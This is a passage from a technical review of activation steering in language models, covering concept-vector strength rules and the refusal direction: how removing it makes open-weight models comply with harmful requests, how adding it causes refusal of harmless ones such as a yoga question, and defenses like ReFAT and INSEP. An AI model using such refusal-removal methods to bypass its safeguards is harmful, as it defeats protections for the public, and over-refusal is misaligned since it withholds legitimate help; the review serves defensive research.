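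| ‖w‖ | Probability of toxicity | ε for a target of 0.1 | ε for a target of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | −5.89 | −19.92 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −2.60 | −6.11 |
| 20 | almost 1 | −1.61 | −1.96 |

The classifier that gives the prompt the lowest probability of being toxic produces the strongest push. Whether an activation is steered can also depend on the classifier. With a target of 0.1, an activation at D = −0.5 gets a push of −0.60 when ‖w‖ = 2, but no push when ‖w‖ = 20.

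These differences can easily arise in practice, because a few hundred or thousand examples rarely pin down ‖w‖. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a flat boundary that separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. With perfect separation, making w longer always improves the fit. If every training activation lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, on the correct side, the average training loss is

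log(1 + exp(−‖w‖))

This is 0.13 at ‖w‖ = 2 and 0.00005 at ‖w‖ = 10, and it keeps falling toward zero as ‖w‖ grows, so training would never converge to a fixed length.

Analysts prevent this with regularization, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. In the example, λ = 0.06 gives ‖w‖ = 2 and λ = 0.0000045 gives ‖w‖ = 10, with the same direction in both cases. With real activations, the penalty usually changes the direction too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, the classifier's direction approaches the one with the widest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

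RAPTOR chooses the penalty λ for each model, layer and concept by trying 100 values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. Across six models and six datasets, accuracy at the best layer was on average 3.1 percentage points higher than with a fixed penalty. The vectors were also more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine between the resulting vectors was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. Difference-in-means vectors were even more stable, at 0.99, but classified less accurately.

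Choosing λ by accuracy helps with the direction but doesn't determine the steering strength. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each activation falls, so the three classifiers in the table above would have the same accuracy. When several penalties tie on accuracy, RAPTOR's published procedure keeps the largest, which tends to produce a short w and therefore strong steering. Anyone repeating a GCAV experiment needs to know the penalty as well as p₀.

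### Controlling several concepts at once

A user might want a reply that is less toxic and more casual. If the vectors for the two concepts overlap, steering along one also changes the probability given by the other concept's classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute all the strengths together, minimizing the sum of their absolute values while requiring every classifier to reach its own target.

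These conditions look complicated because they involve probabilities, but they become linear once the probabilities are converted into log-odds. Let rᵢ be the value that the single-concept formula gives for concept i, and let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between the vectors for concepts i and j. The combined shift has to satisfy

Σⱼ cᵢⱼεⱼ ≤ rᵢ for each concept to remove

Σⱼ cᵢⱼεⱼ ≥ rᵢ for each concept to add

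Suppose the vectors for toxicity and casual language have a cosine of 0.5, as they might if toxic text tends to be informal. Toxicity needs a change of −2.60, as before. The analyst wants to change casual language by either +1 or −1. In each cell, the figure for toxicity comes first:

| Change wanted in casual language | Strengths computed separately | Changes they produce | Strengths computed together |
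|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.60, 1 | −2.10, −0.30 | −4.13, 3.07 |
| −1 | −2.60, −1 | −3.10, −2.30 | −2.60, 0 |

In the first case, adding the two separate pushes misses both targets and makes the activation less casual than before. The pushes partly cancel, so they must be much stronger to reach both targets. In the second case, the toxicity push alone changes casual language by −1.30, which is more than enough, so a second push would overshoot.

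The more similar the vectors are, the larger the strengths needed to move their concepts in opposite directions. At a cosine of 0.9, the strengths in the first case would be −18.4 and 17.6. If the vectors were identical, there would be no solution. An analyst can check the cosines before steering and drop a goal that would need extreme strengths.

Zhang and colleagues tested controlling sentiment, formality and the topic of sport together on Llama-2-7b-chat. They kept the sentiment and formality settings fixed and gradually increased the sport setting. With GCAV, the replies became more about sport, while formality and the success of sentiment control stayed fairly stable and improved slightly. With ActAdd's fixed strengths, the amount of sport barely changed, but formality and sentiment varied considerably.

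This is consistent with the fixed vectors interfering with one another. But ActAdd also derives its vectors differently, from pairs of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of GCAV's advantage came from computing the strengths together. Adding GCAV's own vectors at fixed strengths would have separated the two explanations.

Other work supports the concern about interference. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rated their emotions after each sentence. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Linear constraints could limit such side effects only for concepts the analyst includes, and only to the extent that the classifiers' probabilities reflect what the model writes.

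### Choosing which layers to steer

Each layer has its own classifier and concept vector, so the analyst also has to decide which layers to steer. A natural choice is the layers with the most accurate classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentiment control with Llama-2-7b-chat, steering layers 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30 in turn. Control worked best just after the tenth layer and then declined. From about the fifth layer onward, steering success rose and fell with classifier accuracy.

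That is encouraging, but the evidence is only six success rates for one concept in one model. Classifier accuracy and steering success may both peak in the middle layers for separate reasons. For example, early layers may not yet have combined the words into an overall sentiment, while steering applied in late layers has little remaining computation to influence.

A study of speech recognition found a much less regular relationship. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, trained classifiers to read speakers' sex, age and accent from the activations of three speech models. They then pushed the activations of groups with higher error rates toward those of groups with lower ones, hoping to reduce transcription errors. They compared each layer's classifier accuracy with the largest benefit from steering there, using a rank correlation:

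| Model and attribute | Type of vector | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | Difference in means | 0.00 |
| Whisper, sex | Classifier | −0.29 |
| HuBERT, age (Common Voice recordings) | Difference in means | 0.64 |
| HuBERT, age (Speech Accent Archive) | Classifier | 0.51 |

For Whisper with the difference in means, the classifier was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. For HuBERT on the Common Voice recordings, the classifier was most accurate at layer 13 and steering helped most at layer 12. Classifier accuracy was therefore a useful guide to the best steering layer only in some settings.

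This is only a partial counterexample to GCAV's result. The sentiment classifier detected the property the researchers wanted to control, whereas the speech classifier detected the speaker's sex, which may have very little effect on the outcome measured, the number of wrong words. Classifier accuracy is probably a better guide when the concept and the desired outcome are the same.

Steering a single layer may not be enough, even if the probe there is accurate. Bigelow and colleagues steered at a layer where their linear probes for emotions were near their peak accuracy. When they added a probe's vector at that layer alone, probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings did not change. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. The paper's text gives the range as seven layers, and its figure shows layers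 7 to 14.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers corrected the change when the probe's vector was added at a single layer. But they also found that a difference-in-means vector worked at a single layer, which a general tendency to correct any change would not explain. Another possibility is that the later layers made little use of the probe's particular direction. The difference-in-means vector affected other emotions less than the probe's vector did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

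Steering several layers makes a fixed strength riskier. If a shift of −2.60 carried over completely from layer to layer, adding it at seven layers in the same direction would move the activation by −18.2. With GCAV's rule, the activation would already meet the classifier's target at the second layer, so ε would be 0 from then on. If the shift faded, the rule would add only enough to meet the target again. This is a good reason to compute the strength separately at each layer, provided the classifiers are reliable.

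### RAPTOR and the cost of extreme targets

Gao and colleagues combined RAPTOR's vectors with GCAV's strength rule and set much more extreme target probabilities of 0.9999 when adding a concept and 0.0001 when removing it. They steered up to 26 layers and tested eight combinations of dataset and direction, including steering toward and away from hate speech.

The classifiers reached their targets for every prompt at every layer tested. The formula guarantees this, because it solves for exactly the shift that reaches the target. Depending on the setting, between 54% and 83% of prompt-layer combinations needed a shift. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but one shift away from hate speech had a strength of 249.

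The largest pushes were mostly in the last few layers. In six of the eight settings, the median strength at the layer with the largest push equaled the maximum, so at least half of the prompts steered there got essentially the same push. This may be because ‖w‖ was small in those layers. The term logit(p₀)/‖w‖ would then be much larger than the differences in D between prompts, so the strength would be nearly constant even though it is computed for each prompt. For example, with a target p₀ of 0.0001 and an activation on the boundary, ‖w‖ = 0.037 would produce a push of 249.

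In three of the eight settings, Gao and colleagues skipped layers where the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples fell below a minimum. The minimum was 70% for both directions on a dataset of true and false facts and 80% for steering toward positive sentiment. They used no minimum for hate speech, where an 80% minimum would probably have ruled out every layer, since even the best layers averaged 74% to 79% accuracy across the six models.

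### Deciding when not to steer

GCAV leaves an activation unchanged if its probability is already low enough, but the analyst chooses that threshold by hand. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), a method that calibrates when and how much to steer. MERA abstains, leaving the activations unchanged, when it can't make a confident correction.

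MERA uses linear probes that predict the model's error on a task. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets out the problem, MERA looks for the shortest vector d that brings the predicted probability of error p̂ down to a threshold α:

minimize ‖d‖² subject to p̂(e + d) ≤ α

If p̂ comes from a logistic classifier, the solution is GCAV's shift, because no shorter shift reaches the target. The main difference is that MERA calibrates α, whereas GCAV takes p₀ as given.

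Calibration could also remove the arbitrary effect of ‖w‖. The rule depends on the threshold only through logit(α)/‖w‖, so if an analyst chooses α by measuring how well the steered model performs, a change in ‖w‖ leads to a different α but the same push. In the toxicity example, the classifier with ‖w‖ = 20 would produce the original push of −2.60 if α were about 3 in 10 billion, which would work as a setting for steering strength even though it makes no sense as a probability of toxicity.

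Hedström and colleagues describe MERA as provably improving performance or abstaining. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reports that it consistently outperformed several steering methods, including one that adds a difference in means at a fixed strength. The same paper notes that MERA is designed mainly for supervised tasks, which have a correct answer to calibrate against, and that its evaluation doesn't measure whether the generated text is plausible. Toxicity in open-ended replies has no such correct answer, so the analyst would need a separate toxicity score and a measure of fluency.

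*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared MERA with its own adaptive method, DSAS, on how much they reduced toxicity and how well they preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MERA improved on ITI, an earlier steering method, in every setting. On Gemma 2 2B it was about as good as ITI combined with DSAS. In the other settings its trade-off was worse than that of every method combined with DSAS, and the gaps were especially large on two Qwen 2.5 models. DSAS's developers ran this comparison, and multiple-choice accuracy can stay high when a model's writing has broken down, as the autoencoder experiments on GPT-2 showed. The results still suggest that the shortest shift to a threshold isn't always the best one.

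Abstaining from steering works only as well as the classifier that decides when to steer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used a probe to estimate whether a model was heading for a correct answer to a medical question, and steered the model when the estimate was low. The estimate was below 0.5 for more than 93% of intermediate tokens, so the model was steered almost constantly. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduced the share to 61%. On 300 questions, the best version corrected 45 answers and spoiled 37. This raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

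Sadeghi and Becker tried something similar with factual questions, steering three models toward saying they did not know the answer. Without a probe to select questions, this raised the share of "don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it had answered wrongly and consistently. They then steered the models only on questions that a probe flagged. This protected correct answers, but only Qwen3.5-9B passed their full test, which also required keeping at least 80% of the gain on the inconsistent errors.

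### Why reaching the target does not guarantee the output

In the RAPTOR experiments, steering changed the classifiers' probabilities far more than it changed the text. Gao and colleagues steered continuations of 100 neutral film-review prompts toward a chosen sentiment, using three random seeds per prompt. A language model then scored the target sentiment in each continuation from 1 to 10, without being told which method had produced it. The score rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR, compared with 2.14 for vectors from the Gaussian method of *Beyond Single Concept Vector* under the same strength rule. RAPTOR's vectors worked better, but the sentiment remained weak even though the rule aims to make the classifier nearly certain of it.

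The quality and naturalness scores were high, at about 7.9, but they cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced valid text. The other 140 include many of the cases where steering is most likely to have done damage. The overall steering success score is also hard to interpret, because the unsteered text scored 5.61 and RAPTOR's text only 6.05.

In one of the paper's examples, Gao and colleagues pushed the activations toward hate speech until the classifiers reached their target, and the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." The classifiers may partly have learned to recognize discussion of social groups, which both hateful and tolerant sentences can contain.

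A steering push can reach the classifier's target mostly by changing information that has no effect on the reply. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first affects how toxic the reply is, and the second only records that the prompt contains an insult. If both help to identify toxic examples, the classifier might learn w = (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2. The push of −2.60 changes the first number by −1.56 and the second by −2.08. The classifier's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.1, but 64% of the change in log-odds comes from the second number, which doesn't affect the reply. Sadeghi and Becker found a related mismatch in real models, where the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

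The labels can cause the same problem. GCAV-Input labels its examples by prompt, so lowering its classifier's probability only makes the activation resemble one from a prompt that asks for non-toxic text. A model can still write something toxic after such a prompt.

Extreme target probabilities can also push activations beyond the range of the classifier's examples. A well-calibrated classifier that is right about 75% of the time will often give real hate speech a probability near 0.75, or log-odds of 1.1. A target of 0.9999 means log-odds of 9.2, more than eight times as far from the boundary.

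The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. In one of the speech experiments, Bourrel and colleagues steered activations from recordings of men toward those of women at an early layer of Wav2Vec2. At the next layer, the share that the classifier labeled as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the last layer it was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. The word error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%. In a different setting, steering that brought only 47% of recordings into the target class gave the largest reduction in errors of the 22 final tests, but the reduction was only 0.68 percentage points on 36 recordings.

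A language model can undo the effect of steering partway through its reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted off topic under steering, broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the original question while the steering was still active. They traced part of this behavior to 26 sparse-autoencoder features, and switching these off reduced the self-corrections by 25%. A classifier that reads one activation before the reply begins can't predict whether the model will correct itself several sentences later.

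## How far refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations

The steering experiments described so far only partly changed toxicity and sentiment, but chat models' refusal of harmful requests appears much easier to change. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, reported that interventions guided by a safety-concept vector made seven open-weight models comply with harmful requests, with an average success rate of 99.14% as measured by keyword matching. How worrying this is depends on what keyword matching counts as compliance and on who can carry out such an intervention.

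### What keyword matching counts

Keyword matching searches a reply for typical refusal phrases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a list from 2023 that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". If the reply contains none of the phrases, the attack counts as a success.

A reply can lack these phrases without being harmful or useful. It may be vague, incoherent or off topic, or it may decline in other words, such as "That would get people hurt, so let's talk about something else". A harmful answer can also be miscounted as a refusal, because the list includes "As an", which would match "As an example". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and acknowledges both kinds of error.

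*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a stricter test of whether an attack succeeds. Using its rubric, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a language model judges whether the reply explicitly refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. Earlier automated methods significantly overstated the success of attacks compared with both this test and human judgment, partly because attacks that get past refusal tend to make the model worse at answering.

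Later comparisons reached similar conclusions. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that keyword matching agreed poorly with human judgment and that most other automated methods tended to overestimate jailbreak success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the methods closest to human judgment break the assessment into parts, for example by scoring refusal separately from the quality of the answer.

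The 99.14% success rate that Xu and colleagues report is the share of replies without a stock refusal, and the share that would have helped someone do harm may be much lower. Suppose 991 of 1,000 replies contain no refusal phrase, but 300 of those are too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Keyword matching would give a success rate of 99.1%, although only 69.1% of the replies would be usable. Xu and colleagues also report human evaluations in which their method improved the quality of the replies, so the weakness they found is probably real.

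### Who could exploit the weakness

Changing a model's activations requires access to its internals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access, unmonitored and with no time limit. Users of a hosted service can normally only send text and receive replies, and the company running the service can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw access (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *INSEP*).

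Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that findings like theirs do not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because people could already remove refusal by fine-tuning. That seems right, but it also means that refusal training offers little protection once the weights are public.

The evidence on transfer to other models is weaker. Xu and colleagues say that prompts written with the help of their vectors may also work on GPT-4, a hosted model from 2023, and that changes to activations may carry over between open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear how well prompts developed on open-weight models work on hosted ones. A result for GPT-4 is also weak evidence about the hosted models of 2026.

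### Making a model refuse harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. When they removed the direction of this difference-in-means vector from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added the vector at one layer, the models began to refuse harmless instructions too. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

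Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, repeated the test on eight open-weight models with a differently constructed vector. They sorted and weighted their examples by how strongly the model itself tended to refuse them, whereas Arditi and colleagues had sorted theirs by whether the request was harmful. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was a refusal. One test set had 300 everyday instructions, and the other had safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, from a test suite called XSTest:

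| Model | Everyday requests: before | Everyday requests: after | Safe XSTest requests: before | Safe XSTest requests: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
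| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Six of the eight models refused almost every everyday request. Llama 2 7B and Yi 1.5 6B refused fewer, so the effect of steering depends on the model, at least at the strength that Cyberey and Evans used.

The best layer and token position for finding the direction also vary, even between very similar models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied twelve models built with the same recipe but different random seeds. For each combination of layer and token position, the researchers checked whether the resulting direction induced refusal, left ordinary replies nearly unchanged and came from early enough in the network. The most successful combination passed in five of the twelve models. A model that fails at one combination may still have a working refusal direction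 at another, but an auditor can't assume that the right layer and token position for one model will suit another.

### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

A vector that induces refusal could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or merely the wording of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues said that the meaning of their directions remained unclear, and that the term "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does.

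In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harm from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds between the request and the reply.

At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_R) and for harmless requests that it accepted (μ_A). They then scored the activation e of a new request by

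s(e) = cos(e, μ_R) − cos(e, μ_A)

A positive score means that the activation is more similar to those of refused harmful requests. Ordinary requests can't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful ones are refused and the harmless ones accepted. The informative cases are the model's mistakes:

| Request | Last token of the request | Last formatting token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
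| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore group mainly by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by how the model responds at the end of the formatting. This pattern is an average over many requests, and some individual requests did not fit it.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, both as differences in means. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. They counted refusals by keyword matching, which is less of a problem here because the aim was to produce refusals.

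In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This alone is weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because the directions come from different tokens and a model might represent the same concept differently at each.

Zhao and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer is "No". A vector that makes the model represent the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more likely to refuse should leave it as "No".

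In Qwen2, steering toward harmfulness moved the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left them at "No". Results were similar for other models and other versions of the question. A general push toward refusing can't explain the shift to "Certainly", because that is a word of agreement. The refusal direction may just favor words like "No", which would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that it mostly represents surface signals of refusal.

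Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples until the models began to accept harmful requests. The models' internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed, which is one reason to consider basing a monitor on it. But they report similar results for the refusal representation, which is harder to explain if that representation records the model's decision, because the decision had changed.

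### How many refusal directions there are

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimized each direction for its effect on refusal, rather than averaging activations, and penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

The penalty matters because the difference-in-means direction seems to contain information that refusal doesn't need. Removing that direction from Gemma 2 9B also lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1% to 52.8%, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7%. Across seven models, optimization reduced this loss by 40% on average.

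Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe each region as a cone built from perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains infinitely many directions, such as (0.6, 0.8). The λ values can't be negative, because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

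Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, particularly in the smaller Qwen models, so a model with a five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily have five equally good refusal directions. They optimized all the directions toward the same example replies, which may have limited the variety of mechanisms they could find, and they don't rule out other mechanisms outside the cones.

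Perpendicular directions may affect each other. Removing one direction doesn't change the activation's component along a perpendicular one at that layer, but the next layer can combine the two. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the next layer replaces the second number with max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 3), which is 2. Setting the first number to 0 leaves the second at 2 in the current layer but makes it 0 in the next. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between two perpendicular refusal directions. Steering an apparently unrelated trait could accidentally weaken refusal in the same way.

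They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer examined. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, and each affected refusal significantly more than random vectors did. The effect weakened with each additional direction they looked for.

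This can be consistent with the finding that one direction is enough to control refusal. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 5, and a harmful request gives each a value of 3. The model refuses because the total is 6, but if it lost either signal, the total would be 3 and it would not refuse. Adding 6 to either signal would also make it refuse a harmless request. This model has two refusal directions, but neither can make up for the loss of the other. If a harmful request gave each signal a value of 6, the model could lose one and still refuse.

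Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models have no such backup. In four models, losing a single direction disabled refusal, even though earlier research had found several refusal directions. They call this a fail-open design because the model complies when part of the refusal mechanism fails.

### What the training data contributes

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals for safety or content-policy reasons were more similar to one another than to refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, since all their categories concerned harmful requests. Steering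 with any of the 11 directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The refusal direction may partly reflect the wording that a model learned for its refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a version of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion parameters and found that the training updates associated with a refusal's first token explained the resulting refusal direction. If most refusals in the training data begin the same way, these updates push the activations in similar directions.

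Labunets measured how widely such changes spread using the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if every training example changes the activations along the same line, and 4 if the changes are equally large along four perpendicular lines. In fine-tuning experiments, more varied refusal openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove with a vector. The study covers one small model, so it doesn't establish how much the wording matters in larger ones.

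The usual refusal vector probably reflects a mix of harmfulness, the model's likely response, and incidental features such as topic and style, because the examples used to compute it differ in all of these. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the vector represents refusal more than harmfulness when it is taken from the last formatting token. Labunets' results suggest that part of the vector is specific to how refusals begin. Calling any such vector a "safety" vector could be misleading, because a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it.

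### Training models to keep refusing

If refusal fails because it relies too much on one direction, training might teach the model to rely on others. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method of this kind called ReFAT. During fine-tuning, they remove the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. The model also practices ordinary refusals and helpful answers. With p as the probability of removing the direction, the loss is the average of

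−p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)
− (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request)
− log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The direction shifts as the model learns, so the method recomputes it every four training steps. The method does not change the activations when the finished model is in use.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training and three other methods. R2D2 trains on adversarial prompts that it updates as the model changes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) disturbs the numerical representation of the input, and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the activations. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies when the refusal direction is missing, averaged over three classifiers that judge the content of the reply:

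| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 44.6 | not completed |
| CAT | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| LAT | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

ReFAT did far better than the alternatives, although it trains models against the same kind of disturbance this test uses. Its advantage was smaller for prompt-based attacks. On Llama 3, ReFAT had a lower rate than LAT for two of the four prompt-based attacks and a higher rate for the other two.

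ReFAT had modest side effects. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.24 to 6.98, and general knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point in all three models. Mistral complied with 88.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 92.4%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. Yu and colleagues report that R2D2 needs about 1,700 times as many total passes through the model as ReFAT, but that figure covers only forward passes. By their own counts, R2D2 needs about 1,000 times as many passes in total. They attribute some of ReFAT's remaining failures to the narrow range of instructions used to compute the direction, and recommend a more varied set.

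*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) tested LAT on Llama 2 7B. The trained model was more robust to refusal vectors from other models, but less robust to a vector computed from its own activations.

Coalson and Hong found that models lacked a backup mechanism for refusal, and tried to train one into them. Each round of their method identifies a refusal direction, removes it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. Across five models and six prompt-based attacks, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and success rates were 90.3% to 97.3% lower than on the original models. The trained models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests.

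The compliance figure matters because a model can become robust by refusing too much. In the same study, ordinary refusal training cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the model's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 72% to 30%. The 1.6% figure is most relevant to hosted models, because the attacks it measures used prompts rather than direct changes to the activations.

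Brugere and colleagues argue that methods such as ReFAT leave harmful and harmless requests easy to separate along the refusal direction, so the resulting robustness depends on the particular estimate used in training. Their own method, INSEP, reduces the separation. If m₁ and m₀ are the average measurements of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances, the separation at a layer is

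d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

With averages of 6 and 1 and variances of 1, d is 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4 and 3 with the variances unchanged, d falls to 0.5. Halving every activation would leave d unchanged, so the model can't lower it just by shrinking its activations. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful answers. A model that still refuses correctly after this training must be using something other than a simple difference along that direction.

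Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses, including ReFAT and LAT, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They retrained every defense three times on each model and repeated the attacks with three random seeds, because results can vary between training runs and between seeds. Earlier studies of defenses against the removal of refusal directions had used at most five models and four competing defenses.

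They also measured whether replies were coherent and direct, whether the model refused harmless requests, and how much general knowledge it kept. A harm score alone counts evasive or meaningless replies as successes for the defense, while keyword matching counts them as successes for the attack, so two studies could score the same garbled reply in opposite ways.

INSEP ranked first on average composite score across the eight models. Its developers designed the score and ran the comparison, so independent tests would be valuable. They also left out fine-tuning on harmful examples, which they treat as a separate threat. Anyone with a model's weights can attempt this, so the results don't show that a model with released weights would keep refusing.

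## Steering toward safer answers, and how steering can weaken refusal by accident

ReFAT and the other defenses described so far retrain the model. A developer can also steer the model toward refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. But adding a refusal vector on every prompt makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga, so safety steering needs some way to leave those requests unaffected.

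### Refusing only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used two vectors. A condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and a behavior vector v induces refusal. The steered activation is

e′ = e + fαv

where α sets the strength and f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To check the condition, they project e onto c, compute the cosine between e and its projection, and compare the result with a threshold. This cosine simplifies to

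cos(e, proj_c e) = |cos(e, c)|

so an activation pointing toward c and one pointing directly away from it get the same value. A search over the training examples chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether values above or below the threshold count as harmful. For one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose values below 0.048, so the method induced refusal when the activation had almost no component along the "harmful" vector. The condition vector may separate the two kinds of prompt well, but it doesn't necessarily point toward harm.

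Lee and colleagues computed the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions. They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. These are the percentages of prompts refused:

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Harmless: before | Harmless: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
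| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

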